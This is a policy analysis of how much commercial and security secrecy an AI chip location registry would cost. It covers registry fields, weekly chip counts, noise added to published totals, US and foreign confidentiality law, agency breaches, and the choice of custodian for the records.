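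Much less is known about smaller owners. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates attributes roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia chips to a group of companies, including dozens of neoclouds, that Epoch can't fully break down. Epoch also estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth of Nvidia computing power was smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Public data are therefore weakest on smuggling, which tracking is meant to detect.

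Customs records give the public only a partial view of chip shipments. US export filings are confidential. US customs releases information on cargo that arrives by sea, but expensive servers usually travel by air. Trade-data companies sell some other countries' shipment records, which can link a named importer to a particular server model, but coverage is patchy.

Outsiders know least about who rents the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers only five large developers and gives wide ranges for how much computing power they use, such as the equivalent of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100s for Google DeepMind in December 2025. Epoch's researchers write that the arrangement between a developer and a cloud company at a given site is often secret.

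### Six fields and four kinds of company

A registry would reveal much more new information about some companies than about others. The table compares a large cloud company, a small cloud provider, a startup that rents chips and a defense customer outside the United States. The defense customer is foreign because the Chip Security Act, in the August 2025 text on file with the House Rules Committee (2025), doesn't cover chips that stay at American sites. The ratings are judgments based on what is public today.

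| Field | Large cloud company | Small cloud provider | Startup renting chips | Foreign defense customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count per site | Some: an exact figure replaces an estimate | Much: often no public figure exists | Little, unless it rents the whole site | Much: the scale of a program |
| Exact site | Little for a large campus | Some: it may lease part of a building | Little by itself | Very much, if the site is unmarked |
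| Owner | Little | Some | None: it owns no chips | Some: may identify a contractor |
| Customer | Much | Very much: its client list | Much: its supplier, perhaps its existence | Very much |
| Time series | Much | Much | Much, if tied to its name | Very much |
| Power use | Little for capacity, some for actual use | Much: shows idle chips | Some: shows when it is working | Much: shows activity |

Ownership is the least sensitive field for large companies, which publicize their purchases. In January 2024, Meta announced that it would buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper processors that year. A small private company publishes no such figures, and its lenders and landlord may be the only outsiders who know what it owns. But a company-wide total is of little use to a rival, and CoreWeave has done well since disclosing its total.

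A chip count for each site would reveal the size of a cluster, which no public dataset gives for most owners. Epoch AI's ownership data list the period, manufacturer, owner and chip type but not the site, according to its *Records*. The registry would mainly narrow Epoch's estimated range for a big campus, but for a small provider with 2,000 chips in a rented hall, it would reveal the count for the first time.

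The customer field would add the most to public knowledge when a provider or its customer has something to hide. A small provider may have only ten clients, so one leak could expose its whole client list. The records could also expose a startup that is working in secret, or one that might have told investors it trains its own models when it rents hardly any chips. A defense ministry's name alone could give away a classified project.

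Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that a chip's location means little unless regulators know who is using it, and recommends monitoring buyers, end uses and cloud services instead. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law also doubts, in *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, that BIS could make sense of location data without more context. Both may be right about enforcement, since anyone could be using a server in Singapore. But their argument is hard to reconcile with the secrecy objection, because the missing context is largely customers' names and activities, which are more sensitive than the location.

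#### Power use

Neither the Act nor the November rule requires power readings, though Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects them. Power capacity is often visible from outside, but actual consumption is harder to observe. Epoch estimates that it is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. A much lower reading would reveal idle chips to a provider's rivals as well as its supplier.

European data center companies have fought openly to keep site-level energy figures secret. When the EU drew up a reporting scheme for energy and water use, DIGITALEUROPE (2024), an industry association, demanded measures to prevent disclosure of confidential business information. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that the European Commission had adopted, almost word for word, a confidentiality clause proposed by the association and Microsoft. The clause covers all information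 on individual data centers.

This shows that the companies value the secrecy, but commercial rivalry may not be the main reason, because energy and water figures also attract criticism from neighbors and environmental groups. EU law is inconsistent about how sensitive these figures are. EUDCA, the European data center association, points out that another EU text requires member states to make operators publish each site's owner, operator, municipality and energy figures. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to drop the confidentiality clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

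The US government is also starting to ask companies about their power use. EIA (2026), the federal energy statistics agency, identified 196 companies for a voluntary pilot survey, and the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) says a mandatory one will follow. Governments may therefore learn how much power companies use whether or not chip tracking becomes mandatory.

### What weekly counts would show

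A series of chip counts can show what a company is about to do, even though any single count soon goes out of date. An example would be a registry's weekly counts of the H100s in a Malaysian building rented entirely by one AI developer.

| Week | Chips at the site |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 8,000 |
| 7 | 15,000 |
| 8 | 24,000 |
| 9 | 33,000 |
| 10 onward | 40,000 |

A rival who saw these figures in week 10 could guess that the developer had finished preparing for a large training run. It could also estimate how large. If training achieved 40 percent of the H100's peak of 990 trillion operations per second, then over 90 days the new cluster could perform

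40,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The original 8,000 chips would have needed 450 days. The rival could therefore expect a much bigger model than the developer could have trained before, with training over by about week 23, and could hurry its own release or warn its investors.

The rival might be wrong, because the developer could have added the chips to serve existing users. Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. The rival would also need to know who rents the building, because the counts alone would show only that somebody in Malaysia was expanding.

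Weekly chip counts would show a rival when an operator fills a data center. Satellite images can show a new building months before any chips arrive, but not the week they are installed. CoreWeave took about three months to earn revenue from new processors in early 2025, and by the end of the year it had installed more than 50,000 within weeks of getting access to the space. Weekly counts would reveal the most when an operator replaces old chips in an existing building or when one tenant takes over from another, because satellite images show very little of either change.

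Now suppose that the developer's provider instead reports once a year, and only on whether all its exported chips are still outside the destinations of concern. It would answer "yes" whether it had 8,000 chips or 40,000, so the rival would learn nothing about the build-up. But smugglers could have nearly a year before anyone noticed a diversion.

Asking more often would fix that without revealing the build-up. Fifty-two weekly answers of "yes" reveal no more about growth than one does, provided that each covers the provider's whole stock of chips. But if every chip sends its own "yes", anyone who collects the answers can count them to work out how many chips the provider had each week. A single answer for the whole stock avoids this, but an auditor then has to check that the provider hasn't left any chips out.

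### A list of targets

Hoefer's main security worry is that tracking could "broadcast sensitive locations". A registry with exact addresses would help a saboteur, but a hostile state can find a large data center without one, as recent attacks show. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that on 1 March 2026 Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates region. An analysis from Georgia Tech calls this the first time a country has deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime.

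Kahn (2026) wrote in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that data centers "have an address". Many of those addresses are easy to look up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions Google's directory of its sites and several independent maps, though their accuracy varies. Leaving a large campus out of a registry would therefore do very little to protect it.

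The objection that a list of chip locations would help thieves is much stronger for small sites. A few racks in an ordinary office building don't show up on satellite images, and the neighbors may not know they are there. Five hundred processors at $30,000 to $40,000 each are worth $15 million to $20 million, and a small site probably has fewer guards than a big campus.

A registry could help an attacker choose a target even among large sites. Public maps show where these sites are but seldom show who depends on them. A saboteur who saw the registry's customer field could pick the site that serves a particular bank or ministry. A spy could find out which small provider hosts a defense contractor and try to recruit one of the provider's technicians.

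Most of this danger comes from the exact address and the customer's name, so a registry that left them out would be much safer. A country, or a ping result accurate to 50 miles, is too imprecise to help someone plan a burglary. Leaving defense sites out of the registry altogether would not fully hide them. If the chipmaker's shipment records showed 3,000 chips going to a country and the registry listed only 2,400, anyone with both could see that 600 were at unlisted sites.

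### Publishing totals and adding noise

Governments may want to publish some of what they collect, for instance how many AI chips each country has. The usual precaution is aggregation, which means publishing only totals. The EU's energy reporting scheme already does this. According to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024), the Commission may publish the figures it receives only as totals for each member state and for the EU. (Confidentiality hasn't produced good reporting so far. Schmidt and Joyner found that only 36 percent of eligible data centers, about 770, had reported.)

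Totals can still reveal information about individual companies when only a few are counted. Suppose three companies in a small country have 20,000, 6,000 and 4,000 chips, and the government publishes the total of 30,000. The largest company can subtract its own chips and learn that its two competitors have 10,000 between them. If the next total is 42,000 and only one company has opened a new site, anyone can infer that it added 12,000 chips.

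Statisticians can blur such figures by adding a random number, or noise, to each total before publishing it. In a standard method called differential privacy, the typical error is

typical error = D / ε

where D is the largest change that the noise has to hide and ε sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting more. To hide a delivery of 1,000 chips with ε = 1, the typical error is 1,000 chips, and 95 percent of published figures fall within about 3,000 of the truth. The government might publish 30,700 instead of 30,000. Any given figure would be at most about 2.7 times as likely with the delivery as without it, so a competitor couldn't tell with any confidence whether the delivery had taken place.

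That noise wouldn't hide the 12,000-chip expansion. To hide the presence of the largest company, which has 20,000 chips, the typical error would have to be 20,000, and that would make a total of 30,000 meaningless. In a country with two million chips, the same error would be only 1 percent of the total, so noise works well only in large markets.

Frequent publication also weakens the protection. If the total stayed the same for a year and the government published it every week with fresh noise, a reader could average the 52 figures and usually get within a few hundred chips of the truth. The government would have to publish less often or add more noise each time.

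Published totals with noise added would not help an investigator find one smuggled chip, and neither would the medians from Commerce's 2021 request. If the totals are typically off by 1,000 processors, a missing shipment of 600 would be too small to detect. The custodian therefore has to keep the individual records, and adding noise to the published totals does not protect the companies if a hacker copies those records.

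### Where the secrecy cost lies

Revealing the customer's name would do the most harm, followed by revealing frequent counts of the chips at each site. Together they would let a competitor follow a company's plans almost in real time. Exact addresses are very sensitive for small and military sites but hardly sensitive for big campuses. Disclosing the owner's identity and the country where a chip is located would do little harm in most cases, which supports the claim that a basic location check isn't very sensitive.

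How sensitive the Chip Security Act's optional record would be depends on how Commerce defines "location" and "current end-user". A record of countries and data center operators would be fairly harmless, but street addresses and cloud customers are two of the most sensitive fields, and keeping them up to date would also produce a history of how they change.

The value of site counts to a rival is less certain but testable. Operators could privately give an auditor the true counts for a sample of sites, including some below 10 megawatts, and the auditor could compare them with outside analysts' estimates. If the analysts were usually within 10 or 20 percent, rivals would learn little more from a registry. Researchers could also give industry experts old weekly counts without names and ask them to identify the customers and predict their next releases. Removing names would be reasonable protection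 if most of the experts failed, but if they succeeded, even a registry without customer names would need strict limits on who could read it.

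## Whether law and custody can keep the records confidential

Existing American law keeps export records from the public fairly well, but it lets them circulate quite freely inside the government and doesn't cover files that private suppliers keep. Hackers are probably a bigger threat than lawful disclosure. They have broken into the Commerce Department's systems several times, and in November 2026 Canada found that hackers had taken files from its export permit system.

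### Secrecy under American law

The main confidentiality provision is 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), which Congress enacted in 2018 as part of the export control statute's enforcement section. It requires BIS to withhold from the public information it obtains through license applications, reporting requirements, investigations or other work under the statute. The provision already covers the monthly reports under the November rule, and the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would extend it to that Act's records. It protects German companies' information as well as American companies' information.

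The Secretary of Commerce can still release the information after determining that doing so is in the national interest. The statute doesn't define "national interest" or require the Secretary to warn the company first. The next section of the code exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a company would struggle to get a court to stop the release.

Congress has easier access, since the chairman or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can get any of these records on request. The committee can't reveal what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. Agencies that enforce export controls must share relevant information with one another, and BIS may share it with other agencies case by case. Under these rules, a customer list could reach several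 departments and a congressional committee.

The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, is a minor threat because Section 4820(h) blocks such requests. If a court found that the section didn't cover some record, the company could rely on a separate exemption for confidential commercial information, which the Supreme Court widened in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A data center's customer list would usually pass that test.

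The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. Violators can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. But the Supreme Court decided in 1979 that companies can't sue under the Act, and it generally doesn't apply to private auditors or suppliers.

None of these laws protects the customer information that a supplier collects under the November rule and keeps in its own files. The operator has to rely on its contract with the supplier and on ordinary trade-secret law. BIS can also demand these files, because section 4820 lets it obtain records from anyone subject to the export control statute.

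### Constitutional limits on demanding the records

An American company could also argue that the Constitution limits what BIS may demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. Owners who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The hotels accepted that they had to keep the records. The Court objected that an owner had no chance to have a judge or other neutral official review the demand before facing punishment.

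Under the reasoning in *Patel*, Congress could make an American cloud company keep a list of its customers, but an inspector probably couldn't demand it on the spot. BIS's subpoena power fits the ruling, since a company that refuses a subpoena gets a court hearing. BIS also has a separate power to "require, inspect, and obtain" records, for which the statute provides no hearing. The government might argue that AI chip exporters are a closely regulated industry, where the rule is looser, but the Court named only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

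Regular reports on every customer would be more vulnerable to a court challenge. In 2018, New York City passed a law requiring Airbnb and its competitors to report every month on all their listings in the city, including hosts' names, addresses and fees. A federal judge blocked the law in January 2019, before it took effect. He found that the platforms had their own privacy interest in their customer records, and that the city's demand for all of them every month, without suspicion of anyone in particular, was probably an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. The two sides settled in 2020 on narrower reports.

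A monthly demand for every cloud customer's name would look much like New York's law. But a trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts, and higher courts have allowed bulk reporting in other fields. The Supreme Court upheld compulsory bank reports of large cash transactions in 1974. In December 2025, a federal appeals court upheld a law that made companies report their owners to the Treasury. Courts would probably also uphold the November rule's monthly export reports, which cover specific shipments.

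Customers would have a weaker case than the cloud company. Since 1976, the Supreme Court has generally held that people have no Fourth Amendment protection for the records a business keeps about them, but it made an exception in 2018 for long-term phone location histories.

If the government discloses a company's records, the company may have a claim under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to get its pesticides approved. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay for disclosing them. But Monsanto could reasonably expect secrecy only for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the pesticide statute expressly guaranteed it. The Trade Secrets Act alone did not guarantee secrecy. After 1978, Monsanto submitted data knowing that the agency could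 disclose some of it.

A chip exporter could cite section 4820(h) as a similar guarantee, and the government would reply that the exporter knew about the national-interest exception. Even if the exporter won, it would get only compensation, because Monsanto couldn't block the disclosure as long as it could sue for payment. The ruling wouldn't help an exporter whose records were hacked, since the government wouldn't have taken anything.

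These cases would mainly help chipmakers, server builders and American cloud companies with sites abroad, because neither the Chip Security Act nor the November rule covers chips that stay in American data centers.

### Operators outside the United States

A Malaysian or German operator has almost none of this protection. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to searches of nonresident foreigners' property abroad. In 2020 it held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

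BIS can't enter a data center in Johor at will, but it can make access a condition of allowing chip exports there. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that data centers in the Validated End User program, since abolished, might have to admit American inspectors and bar people who worked for certain entities. BIS can also attach conditions to ordinary licenses.

European law partly protects the records from foreign governments. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign agency's order to hand over personal data has no force in the EU by itself. The transfer needs an international agreement or some other lawful ground. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, restricts foreign governments' access to non-personal data that cloud companies hold in the EU.

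However, both provisions concern demands from governments, and under the November rule a private supplier asks the question. A German operator that wants to answer has to follow the ordinary GDPR rules for any personal data. A duty under American law doesn't count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, so the operator would probably have to show that its interest in buying chips outweighs the individual's interest in privacy. Showing this seems manageable for the name of one controlling shareholder but much harder for a complete screening file.

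Chinese law could prevent a customer from answering a data center operator's questions. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, and another law has a similar rule for personal data. A Malaysian data center's billing records are not stored in China, but the operator may need a Chinese customer to disclose its owners, and a customer that expects the answer to reach BIS may refuse. That refusal would be a red flag, so the operator would probably have to drop the customer or get a license.

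#### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Some foreign governments want the records for themselves. On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced plans for a law requiring data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processors they import. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that they would also have to disclose their locations, operators and hyperscale customers (very large cloud companies). Johari later said the duty would cover only processors subject to US export controls. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) adds that the government expects to introduce a data center bill in Parliament in 2027.

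Johari wants to catch companies that rent data center space, import processors and then re-export them, but his ministry has less information than Washington does. On 1 December he told Parliament that he had asked the United States for a list, saying, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." Malaysian officials want the names partly to create records in a public registry, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

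That request would test section 4820(h). Giving a confidential list to another government may not count as public disclosure, but publishing the names in a registry would. Commerce would have to find that publication was in the national interest, or get Malaysia to keep the list private. Nvidia could provide the names itself if its contracts allowed.

The operators also have secrets to protect from their own government. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some only rent out space and power and may not know who ultimately uses the chips. He wants Malaysia to set up a secure, confidential reporting channel first.

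Johari has suggested that US authorities who need confirmation can ask his government, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). This could protect operators quite well, because Malaysia would keep the records and BIS would ask about particular companies without getting the whole list. But BIS would have to trust the answers, and Johari hasn't said whether operators must report serial numbers or whether anyone will inspect their sites.

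### Break-ins at the agencies and companies

BIS discovered one of the earliest documented intrusions on 13 July 2006, when a senior official couldn't log in to his computer. Investigators found 33 infected computers, 32 of them belonging to BIS. In *Statement for the Record*, Jarrell (2007), a Commerce security manager, testified that they searched eight months of firewall logs but couldn't establish when the intruders had arrived. He said BIS had no evidence of data loss, although one infected computer appeared to be preparing files to send out. BIS disconnected its business computers from the internet.

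In 2020, Commerce confirmed a breach at one of its bureaus, which Reuters identified as its telecommunications agency (Fortune, *Suspected Russian-backed hackers breached U.S. Treasury computers*, 2020). In 2023, a Chinese state-backed group broke into Microsoft email accounts at 22 organizations, including accounts belonging to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and BIS. ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response* reports that the group had access to some accounts for at least six weeks.

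The most useful evidence on BIS is a test in which the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General simulated attacks on three BIS networks (*BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks*, 2025). The testers started inside the networks, as a dishonest employee or a hacker who had already broken in would.

On one network, BIS detected nothing. On the other two, it noticed the testers only after about nine days, when they deliberately tried to set off an alarm. The testers sent out more than 100,000 fictitious records containing social security and passport numbers, and BIS discovered this only in a review four days later. They also guessed the passwords of 847 of 6,638 accounts, and 814 of those 847 still had the same default password. After BIS locked the testers out, they called its helpdesk, which gave them an administrator password without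 checking who they were.

The test also covered BIS's export-licensing software, which couldn't limit employees to their own cases, so a single account could expose all the sensitive trade data in the system. A chip registry built the same way would let one careless official expose every operator's customer list.

BIS accepted all 13 recommendations and said it was working on them, so its security may have improved since the fieldwork ended in April 2025. But in a later audit, Commerce Department OIG (2026) warned that BIS did not keep all documents from its end-use checks in one place and risked losing them.

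A Canadian breach in November 2026 is the closest precedent for the theft of a chip registry. Engadget's *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system* reports that hackers took at least 125,000 files from the system that handles Canada's export permits. Officials discovered the attack on 25 November and took the system offline for three days. The files concern military and commercial permits, but it is not yet public which companies' secrets they contain or whether a competitor has used them.

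Sharing records between agencies gives hackers more places to find them. Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) reports that intruders also got into an unclassified CIA system and the FBI's national law enforcement database in late 2026. The Canadian government attributed attacks on its networks to hackers using AI tools, so evidence from before 2026 may understate the danger.

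Private companies may be no safer than government agencies. In 2022, Nvidia confirmed that hackers had stolen employee passwords and proprietary information. Deloitte, one of the big accounting firms that might audit chip owners, disclosed a breach of its email system in 2017. These incidents don't show whether a company or an agency would protect a registry better, since neither has to reveal every intrusion.

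### Ownership registers

The United States has already tried to collect confidential ownership data from millions of companies. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, required most small companies to report the individuals who controlled them or owned at least 25 percent. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) began collecting the reports in 2024. The register was not public, and anyone who knowingly disclosed its contents without authorization could go to prison for up to five years.

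Lawsuits halted and revived the reporting duty several times. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, which removed more than 99 percent of those originally expected to report. Certain foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to file. This leaves a large gap in chip enforcement, because a Chinese buyer can hide behind an American shell company that no longer has to report its owner.

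On 24 November 2026, FinCEN disclosed that someone had gained unauthorized access to some of its systems. Freedom Bunker's *Treasury Hacked Hours After CIA* (2026) reports that FinCEN didn't say which systems or whether the intruder had taken records. FinCEN gave companies more time to submit ownership reports because of a "service disruption", so the incident may have affected the ownership register.

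Europe's dispute was about public access to company ownership registers, which a 2018 directive had opened to everybody. A Luxembourg company and an individual owner challenged the directive. On 22 November 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled that public access seriously interfered with owners' rights to privacy and data protection, and that the fight against money laundering didn't justify it. Luxembourg and the Netherlands quickly closed public access. New EU rules from 2024 give access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and civil society groups.

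The ruling didn't stop authorities from using the registers, so it supports a confidential chip registry more than it threatens one. But the public registry Malaysia is considering would be risky in Europe if it named individual owners.

### Secrets in weapons inspections

Nuclear and chemical inspectors have handled industrial secrets for decades. Under the standard safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a country can ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on its own premises. The country does not have to send the information to the agency as long as inspectors can return to examine it. A data center could likewise let an auditor read its customer list on site and take away only the findings.

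The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex requires inspectors to collect only what they need and sets up a commission to settle disputes about breaches. In some inspections, the host can cover sensitive displays and log off computers before the inspectors enter.

American law also protects companies that face chemical inspections. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* exempts their confidential business information from Freedom of Information requests, with exceptions for the treaty organization, Congress, law enforcement and the national interest. The same legislation lets companies sue the US government for harm from inspections, including unauthorized disclosure of their secrets by international inspectors. Section 4820(h) includes no comparable right to sue, and adding one to the Chip Security Act would give Commerce a financial reason to protect the records.

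Confidentiality rules haven't always been enough. Hackers published data from an old IAEA server in 2012, and in 2018 Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi officials. Foreign operators who worry that American chip inspectors would also collect information unrelated to chips can cite that case.

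### Accredited auditors

The think tank IAPS wants BIS to leave most chip inspections to private auditors. Importers of certain products would hire a BIS-accredited auditing firm. The firm would make random visits to data centers, count the servers, pick a few for closer inspection, and report any evidence of a violation to BIS. BIS could require an audit as a license condition, or let audited exports go ahead without a license.

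BIS has too few people to do this itself. Grunewald reports in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that it makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all controlled products and has one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. He estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 per chip. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for sending trained staff to a secure building, but even ten times as much would be negligible compared with the price of the chips.

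The proposal's main attraction for confidentiality is that BIS would normally hear only about suspected violations, but this depends on the details. Avellar and Grunewald, who build on the same proposal, would have auditors upload inspection reports, customer checks and ownership details to a BIS platform. They also suggest giving auditors secure access to the government's confidential export filings. Under their version, BIS would have most of the records, and private firms would see government files they can't see today.

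Like a credential issuer, an auditor that the importer chooses and pays has a reason to overlook problems. BIS could penalize auditors that didn't follow their approved plans, but assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would deal with the incentive more directly. The IAPS proposal would also let manufacturers become auditors. If Nvidia audited Google, it would have the same conflict of interest that chipmakers would have as custodians of the records, so the rules should bar any company that sells chips, servers or cloud computing from becoming an auditor.

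### Comparing the custodians

The table compares BIS, a chipmaker and an accredited auditor with split custody, where several institutions hold shares of the key to encrypted records.

| Custodian | What it sees | Who can compel it | What a breach would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government (BIS) | Whatever it collects from all chipmakers and operators | Congress; other enforcement agencies can obtain relevant records | Potentially every operator, and its customers if BIS collects them |
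| Chipmaker | Its own chips' locations and any customer checks it requests | BIS, American courts and courts where it does business | Its buyers around the world, possibly with performance data |
| Accredited auditor | Its clients' sites and inventories; their customers if the audit requires it | BIS and courts where it has offices | The clients of that firm |
| Split custody | Single holders see no readable entries; enough holders together can open them | Any authority that can compel enough holders | Little that is readable unless thieves also get enough shares |

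BIS offers the clearest legal protection against publication, but it would also be the most valuable target for hackers and has a poor security record. A chipmaker already knows much of the information about its own sales, so leaving that information with it adds little risk, but giving it customer names adds a great deal. Using auditors would spread the records among several firms and limit the damage from any one breach, though a firm that audited half the market would be nearly as valuable a target as BIS.

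Split custody protects best against theft, but it guards against court orders only if the holders of the shares are in different countries. If any two of three shares could open an entry and two holders were American, a US court could order both to cooperate. With one holder in the United States, one in the host country and one in a third country, US authorities would need help from abroad. That would reassure foreign operators but could delay an investigation. Even then, a thief could steal the operator's own readable copy.

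The records could be divided among several custodians. BIS could keep the export filings it already has and receive a yes or no on each chip's location. Customer lists could stay with the operators, where accredited auditors would inspect them without taking copies. Section 4820 very probably lets BIS demand the auditors' working papers today, so Congress would have to limit that power to make this separation legally binding.
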